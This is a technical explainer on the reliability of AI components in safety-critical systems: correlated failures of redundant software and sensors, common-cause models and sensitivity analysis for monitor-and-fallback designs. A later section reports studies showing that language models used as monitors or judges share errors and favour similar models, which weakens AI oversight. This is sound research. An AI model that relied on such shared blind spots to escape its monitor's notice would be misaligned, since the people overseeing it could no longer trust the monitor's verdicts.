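A filter takes computing time, so a car might switch it on only when the images look blurred. To predict the effect of this switching, a model has to follow the conditions over time. Scheerer's program SimExp models the system as a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain with choices. In each state, a strategy selects an action, and the next state depends on the current state, the action and chance. Each step also yields a reward.

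In SimExp, a state combines the system's configuration with the conditions around it, and an action changes the configuration. The reward scores the system's predicted quality, such as its reliability. The program draws a random sequence of conditions, applies the strategy being evaluated at each step, calls a prediction tool for every state it reaches and adds up the rewards. It repeats this many times and averages the totals so engineers can compare strategies.

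Scheerer could compare this part of the work with the existing simulator for DeltaIoT, a network of small wireless sensors that researchers often use to study adaptive systems. The sensors can raise their transmission power to lose fewer data packets or lower it to save energy. Scheerer tested three strategies over 96 time steps: the standard one supplied with DeltaIoT, one that acts when energy use or packet loss exceeds a threshold, and no adaptation. Scheerer's program and the DeltaIoT simulator both ranked them in that order by accumulated reward.

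DeltaIoT's simulator gave energy values between about 14 and 23, while SimExp gave values between 31 and 34.5. Scheerer attributes the difference to Prism, the external tool that calculated energy use for SimExp. Scheerer therefore had to set the threshold strategy's energy limit to 18 in DeltaIoT's simulator and 32 in SimExp, and to adjust the reward in the same way. When Scheerer extended the DeltaIoT simulation of this strategy to 500 steps, its energy use settled at about 22.5, the highest of the three strategies, whereas in SimExp it was the second highest. The agreement on the ranking is evidence for SimExp, but it depends on separate settings for each program and partly on where the simulation stopped.

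A second comparison used a system that distributes work between two servers. SimExp and the simulator SimuLizar ranked three strategies in the same order under all three load patterns. But SimExp used SimuLizar to predict the response times, so the two results were not independent.

Scheerer then returned to the steering networks and compared three strategies for the blur filter: never using it, switching it on and off at random, and using it only when images are blurred. For Chauffeur, the total reward over about 15,000 simulated states was 13,647 without the filter, 13,664 with random switching and 13,663 when the filter was used only on blurred images. Random switching therefore did as well as deliberate switching, and both raised the reward by only about 0.1%.

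Simulation noise can easily hide differences this small. With a perfect steering component, the filter can't improve anything, so all three strategies should have the same reward. Their total reward was the same, but SimExp's estimates of the expected reward ranged from 85.2 to 89.3. Under random switching, the first estimates were 80.5 for Chauffeur and 79.2 for Rambo. Scheerer suspected that these had not settled and repeated the simulation with 20,000 states, which gave 79.4 for Chauffeur and 80.7 for Rambo. The explanation is plausible, but Scheerer reran only the simulation whose result contradicted the expected order, and a designer comparing new safeguards would not know which order to expect.

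### Four classes of analysability

A sensitivity model needs conditions that engineers can list and observe, and a simulation needs a model of how they change. Scheerer doubts that this is always possible. The surroundings of a self-driving car, for example, vary so much that they are difficult to capture in a model. The dissertation therefore proposes four classes that describe how much engineers can establish about a given property of a system, and when:

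| Class | What engineers can establish |
|---|---|
| Static analysability | Whether the system has the property, predicted at design time for all modelled states |
| Monitor analysability | The same for some states; the others need monitors at run time |
| A-posteriori analysability | Nothing at design time; only observation in use, such as logs examined after a failure |
| Non-analysability | Nothing at any time |

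If a team has a good model of a steering system in daylight but no data from tunnels, the system is monitor-analysable, and the team knows that it needs a monitor that recognises tunnels. The class depends on the property being analysed as well as on the system. If a property falls into a low class, Scheerer recommends splitting it into narrower properties that are easier to analyse. For example, a team might be able to analyse "the car stays in its lane on a dry motorway by day" even if it cannot analyse "the car steers safely".

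The definition of the top class requires models that predict the property "with an acceptable degree of accuracy". That accuracy has to be established, and the steering case could not do so because it lacked ground truth. Scheerer describes the classes as preliminary and the classification as highly subjective. The dissertation applies the classification to published descriptions of driver assistance, robots that work with people and aircraft collision avoidance, without expert assessors from those fields.

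### Estimating failures from the operational profile

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, start from a definition of failure that one can count. They consider classifiers, which assign each input to a category, and estimate the "probability of misclassification per random input", or pmi:

pmi = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

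Here x is a possible input, such as an image, and I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Op(x) is the operational profile, a probability density over all possible inputs. The pmi is the long-run share of errors on inputs drawn independently from real use. Unlike Scheerer's rule, it has no constant for the analyst to choose.

Nobody can evaluate this integral directly, because there are far too many possible images and most have no label. Dong and colleagues instead use small regions around labelled images. They rely on r-separation, an observation that in real image collections, two images from different categories are always at least 2r apart, measured by how much their pixels differ. The value of r is typically three to seven times the radius of the regions that researchers use to test robustness, which is whether small changes to an input alter the output.

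Every image in such a region should therefore have the same label as the image at its centre. A computer can generate many slightly altered images there and count the classifier's mistakes without a person having to label them. This provides an oracle at design time, though only near labelled images.

Consistent answers are worth little unless they match the right label. Dong and colleagues point out that a classifier that answers "dog" to everything is perfectly robust but not reliable.

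If the regions cover all inputs without overlapping, the pmi is the sum of their error rates, each weighted by the region's share of the operational profile. Suppose three groups of regions account for 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% of inputs, with error rates of 0.1%, 1% and 50%. The pmi is then 0.0009 + 0.00099 + 0.0005, or about 0.0024. If the third group grows to 1% of inputs and the first shrinks to 89.1%, the pmi of the same classifier nearly triples, to about 0.0069.

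Dong and colleagues estimate the operational profile by fitting a density to data collected in operation. Such data is scarcest for the rare inputs that matter most in the example. Scheerer's method has a simpler form of the same weakness, because the analyst needs to know the share of each condition. But a team can read six shares in a table and dispute them, which is hardly possible with a density over millions of pixel values.

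The two methods also cover different kinds of change. Fog or dusk can alter every pixel by much more than the radius of a small region, so tests of local robustness provide little information about them unless the labelled data already includes foggy and dark images. A sensitivity model represents such changes directly but averages over everything else. The definition of the pmi also assumes that successive inputs are independent. This assumption fits a car's camera poorly, because a classifier that misses an object in one image is likely to miss it in the next.

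Dong and colleagues also use the pmi in a fault tree, but work from the top down. A team first lists hazards in a structured group exercise and decides how much risk the whole system may pose. It then builds the fault tree and divides the permitted risk among the components, which sets a target pmi for the classifier. If the estimated pmi is above the target, the team retrains the classifier and checks it again.

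Only dangerous errors should count, such as classifying a red traffic light as green. The reverse error mostly causes delay. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted way to set the overall target for systems with learning components, but consider average human performance a promising reference.

### From single networks to larger systems

Both methods were developed for small perception models that do one task. In a larger system, one AI component often uses another's output, and a wrong output may spread or do no harm. Scheerer's tool can't represent this because it counts a wrong prediction as a failure at the component that made it, whatever happens later. For a chain of networks, Scheerer suggests a single sensitivity model for the whole chain but expects suitable conditions to be hard to find.

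Later work models the spread of errors explicitly. In *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026), researchers injected errors into the AI components of a simulated autonomous vehicle. Their model has separate rates for primary errors, which start in a component, and propagated errors, which come from another component. It predicted errors more accurately than the reliability models used for comparison. A team could use the distinction to decide where to put a monitor, because preventing a primary error may also prevent the errors that follow from it. However, the rates come from injected errors and may differ from the rates of natural errors.

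For language-model agents, it is less clear which conditions belong in the table. Brightness has no obvious counterpart in a request to fix a program. The kind of task is one candidate, and it may affect two agents differently. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, recommends checking whether an apparent difference between agents comes from the combination of agent and task. It also advises against treating an incident rate as a property of the model alone, and recommends recording each rate with a versioned description of how it was measured. A new prompt, tool or scoring method may therefore invalidate a sensitivity model's table even if the language model has not changed.

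The same review warns against multiplying the reliabilities of components without support for the assumption that they fail independently under given conditions. A sensitivity model partly addresses this problem because it treats each condition separately, like the Bayesian network in the fog example. But if two neural networks both fail more often on bends and the table doesn't list bends, the model will treat their failures as independent and predict too few shared failures.

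## What if the safeguard fails for the same reason as the component it protects?

A safeguard often shares something with the component it protects, such as a sensor or a set of training data. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss designs for self-driving cars in which a safety system checks each planned manoeuvre against the same internal picture of the car's surroundings that the main system uses for planning. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, neither the plan nor the check accounts for that person, so the safety system offers no protection.

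The probability that a component and its safeguard both fail is the component's failure probability times the probability that the safeguard fails when the component has failed. Analysts often use the safeguard's overall failure probability for the second number, which is correct only if the two fail independently. If each fails once in 10,000 demands, multiplying the overall probabilities gives one joint failure in 100 million demands. But if the safeguard also fails in one in ten of the component's failures, the correct figure is one in 100,000, a thousand times higher. Bloomfield and Rushby call this multiplication of overall probabilities simplistic, because some situations are hard for every system.

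### Why hard inputs make failures coincide

Eckhardt and Lee turned this idea into a formula in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They imagined many programmers each writing a program to the same specification. For an input x, θ(x) is the share of these programs that fail on it, so θ measures how difficult the input is. A randomly chosen program fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ over the operational profile.

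Now suppose two programmers from this population work separately. On any one input their programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives E[θ²]. The variance of θ is E[θ²] − (E[θ])², and therefore

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Two programs can therefore fail together more often than independence implies, even if their programmers never communicated. A low failure rate isn't evidence of independence either, because the excess depends on how much difficulty varies across inputs.

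In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and even the hardest cause only 10% of programs to fail. A single program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Two programs fail together on about 6 in a million, nearly 150 times the rate expected if they failed independently. A majority vote among five programs reduces the failure probability about a hundredfold, but the reduction would be more than a hundred-thousandfold if failures were independent. To get below one failure in a billion, a team would need 17 programs instead of the five that would be enough under independence. On very difficult inputs, such as one that causes 60% of programs to fail, adding more programs makes a wrong majority more likely.

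The same reasoning applies to neural networks if θ(x) is the share of possible training runs that would produce a network that fails on x. But the formula describes an average over all pairs of networks. A particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs, but the team has to test them to find out.

### Deliberate diversity

Instead of hoping that two teams will work differently, a company can require them to use different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. Each method now has its own difficulty function, and the probability of a joint failure becomes

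P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose a car encounters half its pedestrians in the dark and half in heavy rain. Its camera misses 2% of them in the dark and 0.2% in the rain, while its radar misses 0.2% in the dark and 2% in the rain. Each sensor misses 1.1% overall, so if their misses were independent overall, both would miss the same pedestrian 121 times per million. If they instead err independently within each condition, the figure is 40 per million. Under the same assumption, it would be 202 for two separately developed cameras with the same strengths and weaknesses. But a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van is hard for both the camera and the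 radar to detect, and enough such cases would make joint misses more common than overall independence implies.

Diversity also has drawbacks. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report that Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps to catch mistakes in the requirements. Such mistakes can make all the versions fail together, so the separation might have allowed some of the shared failures it was meant to prevent.

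### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

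The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, where independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced less than one such case.

Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Version 20, from Irvine, failed on fewer than one input in 1,000 overall, but it failed on all 323 of those inputs. As a fallback, it would not have prevented any of version 8's failures.

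Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero or 180 degrees but not both. That mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. About half of all faults involved two or more programs.

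### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of multi-version programming, and several former students criticised the experiment for years. They objected that the problem was small, the programmers were students and the testing was inadequate, and argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In their own six-version experiment, the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

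In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults cannot show whether programs fail independently, since different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence in the published papers that the UCLA group had tested for independence. A NASA-led team did test for it, using 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs, and also rejected independence. This result is the best answer to the objection about process, because the NASA programmers used a method close to UCLA's. It doesn't address the objections about students and small programs, and Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their own result might not extend to other applications.

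The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. One critic argued that a voting system gives a wrong output only if several programs make the same mistake, whereas Knight and Leveson counted any input on which a majority failed. They replied that a system that produces no answer has failed too. Whether it has depends on whether the system can stop safely, which an aircraft's flight controls cannot do. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signal control in the Gothenburg area and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed, so two different errors at the same moment caused a delay rather than a collision.

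In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program failed with an average probability of 0.0007 and a voting group of three with an average probability of 0.00004, about an 18-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. Knight and Leveson never concluded that using several versions is useless.

Even identical copies can help if they don't receive identical inputs. Littlewood and colleagues describe records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. The pairs survived 82% of software failures because the two machines were rarely in exactly the same state. In a separate experiment, researchers reran Knight and Leveson's programs on slightly altered versions of inputs that had made them fail. Depending on the fault, the second attempt failed between 0% and 99% of the time.

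### Three sensors with a shared cause

The braking example from Werling and colleagues shows how much a small shared cause of failure can matter. They predicted about 1.1 failures to brake in 100,000 encounters by assuming that the three sensors, a camera, a lidar and a radar, fail independently. They made this assumption in a first analysis because the sensors work on different physical principles.

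The beta-factor model is a simple way to add common-cause failures. It assumes that a fraction β of a component's failures come from a shared cause that disables all the redundant components at once, and that the rest are independent. The average sensor here fails with probability 2/1002, or about 0.002, so the shared cause adds β × 0.002 to the result. Each sensor's independent failure probability is multiplied by 1 − β, so the independent part of the result is multiplied by (1 − β)².

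| Shared fraction β | Independent failures per 100,000 | Shared failures per 100,000 | Total | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.8 times |
| 10% | 0.9 | 20.0 | 20.8 | 19 times |

Once β exceeds about half a percent, most of the risk comes from the shared cause. Improving the individual sensors then does little to reduce the risk unless it also reduces their shared failures.

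A single β cannot represent a cause that disables only two of the sensors, although losing two is enough to defeat the vote. Werling and colleagues point out that β is hard to estimate because failures are rare, and they prefer to model known causes explicitly. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so late detection and long braking distances tend to occur together. They also advise keeping a factor in the model if it affects several sensors, even if its effect on each is weak.

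### How much data would rule out a shared cause?

One of the three sensors detected every person in the 1,000 test encounters, so the three never failed together. By the rule of three, this shows with 95% confidence only that the probability of a cause disabling all three is below 0.003. That upper limit is more than 250 times the failure probability predicted by the model that assumes independent failures.

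Engineers would need about 300,000 encounters without a joint failure to bring the bound down to 1 in 100,000. Testing the complete braking system to the same standard would also take about 300,000 encounters, because every shared failure is a failure of the system. Werling and colleagues estimate probabilities by adding one to the number of failures and two to the number of trials, and with their method both tests would need about 100,000 encounters. Testing the sensors separately therefore reduces the number of encounters a hundredfold only if engineers have some other reason to believe that shared causes are rare. If they know nothing about the dependence between failures, they can still calculate bounds, but these may be very wide.

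Engineers need fewer tests if they know what is likely to make the component and its safeguard fail together. Suppose they suspect that low sun blinds the sensors, and 1% of encounters happen in low sun. If 3,000 of these encounters pass without a joint failure, the probability of joint failure in low sun is below 0.001, so low sun adds less than 1 in 100,000 to the overall risk. Engineers can stage the 3,000 encounters on a test track, whereas random testing would need about 300,000 encounters to include that many in low sun. But staged tests only cover causes that someone has thought of, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that difficult cases don't seem to become rarer as engineers examine more of them.

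They also consider it feasible to establish modest confidence in independence, or to detect signs that it is absent, and suggest a design that needs no more than that. Nuclear power stations usually have a control system, a limitation system that intervenes if the plant leaves a safe range, and a shutdown system. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system, which engineers have verified thoroughly. The limitation system mainly has to keep shutdowns rare, because they are disruptive and expensive. A car could similarly have two diverse AI systems and a simple emergency brake built with conventional software. If the AI systems fail together more often than expected, the brake has to act more often, but the safety argument still holds as long as the brake can handle the situation without relying on the same perception software.

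### The monitor and fallback again

The formula for the monitor and fallback used one failure probability, 5%, for the fallback after every alarm. Suppose the fallback still fails 5% of the time after a false alarm but 30% of the time on inputs where the AI component errs, perhaps because fog confuses both. With p = 0.01, the residual risk is

H = 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.30 + 0.0198 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0047

The predicted benefit falls from about 76% to 53%. The safeguard is still worth having, but nearly twice as much risk remains as the team expected.

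Ordinary tests of the fallback would hardly reveal the problem. The component errs on only 1% of inputs, so the fallback's overall failure rate is 5.25% instead of 5%. Distinguishing these two figures reliably would take roughly 30,000 random tests. If the team instead ran the fallback on 100 inputs on which the component had erred, it would see about 30 failures where it expected five. Finding the 100 errors takes about 10,000 demands, and the team can also use them to measure the monitor's coverage. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) likewise recommends that developers base their estimates of failure correlation on experimental data where possible.

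An attacker looks for inputs that make both the component and the safeguard fail, so measurements from ordinary traffic understate how often both will fail under attack.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Multi-version programming used to be expensive. *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people have started experimenting with them again. Developers also use one language model to check another. In both cases, the benefit depends on how often the models make mistakes on the same inputs.

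Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and expected agreement is what that share would be if they erred independently. If both models have error rate e, the second errs on a fraction e + k(1 − e) of the questions the first gets wrong. When e is small, this fraction is close to k, so k plays much the same role as β. With an error rate of 1% and k = 0.3, the second model would err on about 31% of the questions the first gets wrong, compared with 1% if they erred independently.

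Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for the models' confidence in each option. They applied it to 130 language models, sorted them into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

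*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from different companies agreed on wrong answers only slightly less often than models from the same company, by about two percentage points on Helm and seven on Hugging Face, after allowing for other factors such as accuracy. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection between them, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

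Random guessing is a low baseline for matching errors, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared error. But a system that compares two models' answers misses matching errors whatever their cause. Suppose the second model is wrong on 40% of the questions that the first gets wrong. The comparison misses 24% of the first model's errors if 60% of those wrong answers match, and about 13% if only a third match.

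Both studies tested models on multiple-choice questions, and better models now exist. The exact percentages may differ for a current model that monitors an agent's actions, but the trend with accuracy gives no reason to expect them to be lower.

Shared errors can also distort the inputs to an architecture model. Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% against 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. A team that uses such a judge to estimate its component's error rate, p, will tend to get a value that is too low. If the judge also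 decides which errors the monitor missed, the estimated coverage may be too high. Kim and colleagues recommend using verified answers to correct the error rates separately for each pair of model and judge.

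## Which unknown numbers matter most to the prediction?

An architecture model may need dozens of failure parameters, and few teams can measure all of them well. Sensitivity analysis helps a team decide which ones to focus on, but different methods use different definitions of an important input. For the monitor and fallback, one common method ranks the monitor's coverage first and another ranks it last.

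### Derivatives and elasticities

Local sensitivity analysis measures how much the output changes when one input moves slightly away from the analyst's best guess. The basic measure is the derivative. For the residual risk H = p(1 − c) + [pc + (1 − p)a]f, the derivatives are

∂H/∂p = (1 − c) + (c − a)f

∂H/∂c = −p(1 − f)

∂H/∂a = (1 − p)f

∂H/∂f = pc + (1 − p)a

These are hard to compare, because a change of 0.01 is small for the coverage c and enormous for the error probability p. Analysts therefore often use the elasticity, which is the percentage change in the output when an input rises by 1%:

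elasticity = (x/H) · ∂H/∂x

At the starting values (p = 0.01, c = 0.9, a = 0.02 and f = 0.05), the elasticities of the residual risk are about −3.5 for c, 0.6 for both p and f, and 0.4 for a. Coverage (c) seems to matter most, since raising it by 1%, from 0.9 to 0.909, lowers the residual risk by about 3.5%.

Most of this effect comes from expressing the input as coverage, c, rather than as the miss probability, 1 − c. If a monitor's coverage rises by 1%, from 90% to 90.9% of errors, the share it misses falls by 9%, from 10% to 9.1%. If the analyst uses the miss probability as the input, its elasticity is 0.39, the smallest of the four.

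An elasticity also doesn't reflect how wrong the best guess might be. Coverage can rise from 0.9 by at most 11%, whereas p could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Werling and colleagues, whose framework for BMW appears at the end of this section, consider local analysis especially suitable for settings without uncertainty, such as a monitor's alarm threshold. Engineers choose these settings and can adjust them in small steps.

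### One input at a time

An analyst can include the uncertainty by moving each input from its lowest to its highest plausible value while keeping the others at their starting values.

| Input | Range | Predicted benefit B | Residual risk H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error probability p | 0.001–0.02 | −14% to 81% | 0.0011 to 0.0039 |
| Coverage c | 0.7–0.95 | 57% to 80% | 0.0020 to 0.0043 |
| False-alarm rate a | 0.01–0.05 | 61% to 81% | 0.0019 to 0.0039 |
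| Fallback failure probability f | 0.01–0.1 | 61% to 87% | 0.0013 to 0.0039 |

The benefit depends most on p. Varying p changes the benefit by 95 percentage points, compared with 20 to 26 for each of the other inputs, and only p can make the benefit negative by itself. A team deciding whether the monitor is worth having should therefore test the AI component before refining its estimate of the coverage. But if the team has to show a regulator that the residual risk is low, all four inputs matter about equally. So a team should first decide which output its decision depends on and analyse that one.

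The ranking also depends on the range assumed for each unknown number. If earlier tests had narrowed p to between 0.008 and 0.012, the benefit would vary only between 73% and 77%, and p would matter least.

This method can miss interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% lowers the benefit by 20 points when p is 0.01, but by 200 points, from 36% to −164%, when p is 0.001. An analyst who changes one input at a time from the starting values never tests a p of 0.001 together with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

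A poorly chosen starting value can even make an important input appear to have no effect. If the analyst assumes a perfect fallback (f = 0), every false alarm ends safely, so the derivative for the false-alarm rate is zero. The analyst could then conclude that false alarms don't need to be measured. Dario and colleagues assumed a perfect fallback in their results for the runway detector, so an analysis that started from those results would have this problem.

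Varying one input at a time remains popular partly for a practical reason. According to *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020), most such analyses start from inputs with which the model is known to work, and changing only one of them is less likely to make the calculation fail. According to the same review, changing several inputs at once is preferable if the model is nonlinear, as many models are. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) examined 65 engineering papers, of which at least 51 used nonlinear models and 16 varied one input at a time.

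### How much each failure contributes

Reliability engineers have their own measures of importance for the events in a fault tree. One is Birnbaum importance, which is the probability that the system fails if an event happens minus the probability that it fails if the event doesn't. In the example, this equals the derivative of H with respect to the event's probability.

Risk-reduction importance measures how much the risk would fall if an event never happened. As a share of total risk, it is close to Fussell-Vesely importance. *A Hybrid Real-Time Framework for Efficient Fussell-Vesely Importance Evaluation* (2024) describes Fussell-Vesely importance as the most commonly used measure for fault trees. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the risk would rise if the event always happened.

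| Event | Birnbaum importance | Share of risk removed if it never happened | Factor by which risk rises if it always happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI component makes an error | 0.144 | 59% | 59 |
| Monitor misses an error | 0.0095 | 39% | 4.5 |
| Monitor raises a false alarm | 0.0495 | 41% | 21 |
| Fallback fails | 0.0288 | 59% | 12 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some system failures require two of these events. An event's Birnbaum importance does not depend on its own probability, so false alarms rank above fallback failures even though a perfect fallback would remove more risk than a monitor without false alarms. Risk achievement worth instead helps the team decide which parts it most needs to protect from breaking down.

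The analyst also has to decide how finely to divide the events, as *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) points out for nuclear plants. The table lists two ways for the monitor to go wrong, and each accounts for less risk than the fallback does. If the analyst combines them into a single event, "the monitor is wrong", eliminating that event would remove 80% of the risk, which would make the monitor the most important part.

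Perfect components don't exist, however. *RIoTS* (2019), an analysis of supply-chain risks for internet-connected devices, suggests using the best value that engineers could realistically achieve instead of zero. If the team could raise coverage to 95%, the residual risk would fall by 19%. Halving the false-alarm rate to 1% would reduce it by 20%, and reducing the fallback's failures to 2% would reduce it by 35%. If all three changes cost the same, improving the fallback would be the best option.

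All these importance measures treat the probabilities as known. They can help a team choose which component to improve, but they can't show which probability to measure more accurately.

### Morris screening

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together, each over its whole range. In *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, Iooss and Lemaître (2014) distinguish coarse screening, which sorts many inputs, from methods that quantify each input's importance.

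The Morris method is a form of screening. It rescales the inputs so that each runs from 0 to 1, picks a random starting point and changes one input by a step Δ. The resulting change in the output, divided by the step, is the "elementary effect":

EE_i = [Y(x₁, …, x_i + Δ, …, x_k) − Y(x₁, …, x_k)] / Δ

The computer then changes the next input, starting from the new point, and continues until each input has changed once. It repeats the sequence from other random starting points. For four inputs, ten sequences take only 50 runs of the model.

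An input is important if its elementary effects are large on average, ignoring their signs. Effects that vary a lot show that the input has a nonlinear effect or interacts with other inputs. In the example, moving coverage across its range raises the benefit by 22 to 25 points whatever the other values are. The effect of the false-alarm rate varies much more (the earlier drops were 20 and 200 points), so the method would reveal an interaction that one-at-a-time analysis misses.

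Morris screening often ranks inputs in much the same order as methods that need more computation, but it can't measure what share of the uncertainty comes from each input. *Sensitivity analysis and uncertainty quantification of 1D models of the pulmonary circulation* (2018) cites evidence that it agrees well with the total Sobol index. According to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), analysts frequently use it first to find the inputs that deserve a more computationally demanding analysis.

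### Sobol indices

The Sobol method treats the uncertain inputs as random variables and divides the variance of the output Y among them. The first-order index of input X_i is

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

This is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the value of X_i. The total index adds all the interactions in which X_i takes part:

T_i = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except X_i]) / Var(Y)

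The total index T_i is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew every input except X_i. If T_i is close to zero, the analyst can safely fix X_i at any plausible value. Analysts can also calculate an index for every combination of inputs, but *Global sensitivity analysis for optimization with variable selection* (2018) notes that d inputs have 2^d − 1 such indices, so analysts with many inputs usually calculate only the first-order and total indices.

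For the monitor and fallback, the indices follow from the formula for the benefit. The values in the table hold if the four inputs are independent and each is equally likely to take any value in its range above.

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Error probability p | 51% | 72% |
| Fallback failure probability f | 15% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate a | 7% | 18% |
| Coverage c | 3% | 3% |

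Coverage, which had by far the largest elasticity, now ranks last. The first-order indices add up to about 78%, and the other 22% comes from interactions. Almost all of these involve p, a and f, because the three appear together in the term for false alarms.

Larger models have no such shortcut, and estimating the indices may take thousands of runs. *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices* (Kucherenko and Song, 2016) describes a method that takes less computation. It averages derivatives over the whole range of the inputs and uses the averages to calculate bounds on the total index.

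The indices depend on the assumed distributions as well as the ranges. If the analyst considers p as likely to lie between 0.001 and 0.002 as between 0.01 and 0.02, the ranking stays the same, but the average benefit falls from 52% to 26%. The standard formulas also require independent inputs. The inputs here would not be independent if, for example, the AI component and the fallback both do badly in fog and the team doesn't know how much fog to expect.

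An input can also account for a lot of variance without affecting the decision. For example, an input may move the benefit between 40% and 80%, but the team would install the monitor in either case.

### Which measurement could change the decision?

The value of information measures how much better a team's decision would be, on average, if it learned the value of an input first. Let d be the decision, such as whether to install the monitor, and u its utility, meaning how good the outcome is. The value of learning X_i exactly is

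V_i = E[max_d E(u | X_i)] − max_d E(u)

The first term is the expected utility if the team learns X_i and then chooses the best option, and the second is the expected utility if it has to choose now. Learning X_i has no value in this sense if the team would make the same choice whatever it learned.

*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three protection systems that cost €13, €15 and €17 million. The expected damage with each is about €5.3, €0.8 and €0.1 million, so the €15 million system has the lowest total cost. Learning its exact strength is worth €81,000, compared with €459,000 for the cheapest system. If the cheapest turned out to be stronger than expected, the buyer could switch to it and save €2 million. The cost of a failure is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of a third of its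 mean, but learning it is worth only €2,000 because it would hardly ever change the choice.

In the monitor example, suppose the team only wants to minimise failures and considers all values in the ranges equally likely. It expects about 10,500 failures per million demands without the monitor and about 3,950 with it, so it should install the monitor. Learning the coverage alone would not change that decision, because even a monitor with the lowest coverage, 0.7, reduces failures on average. The same is true of learning a alone or f alone.

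There is about a 6% chance that p is below about 0.0021, in which case the team should leave the monitor out. Averaged over all possible values of p, knowing p in advance would prevent 25 failures per million demands. If the team thinks low values of p are more likely, as in the alternative distribution above, it would prevent about 120.

The team can't learn p exactly, but it can estimate it by running tests. Straub and colleagues recommend calculating the value of a planned sample in the same way. For the original distribution, 1,000 random tests of the AI component would be worth only about 7% as much as knowing p exactly. After those tests, the team would leave the monitor out only if it had seen no errors, and even then the case for leaving it out would be weak. Running 10,000 tests would be worth about 83% as much as knowing p exactly.

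The value of learning several unknown numbers generally isn't the sum of the values of learning each one alone. Once the team knows that p is 0.001, for example, testing the fallback becomes worthwhile, because the monitor is then worth installing if the fallback fails less than about 2.7% of the time. A team should therefore repeat the analysis after each round of measurements.

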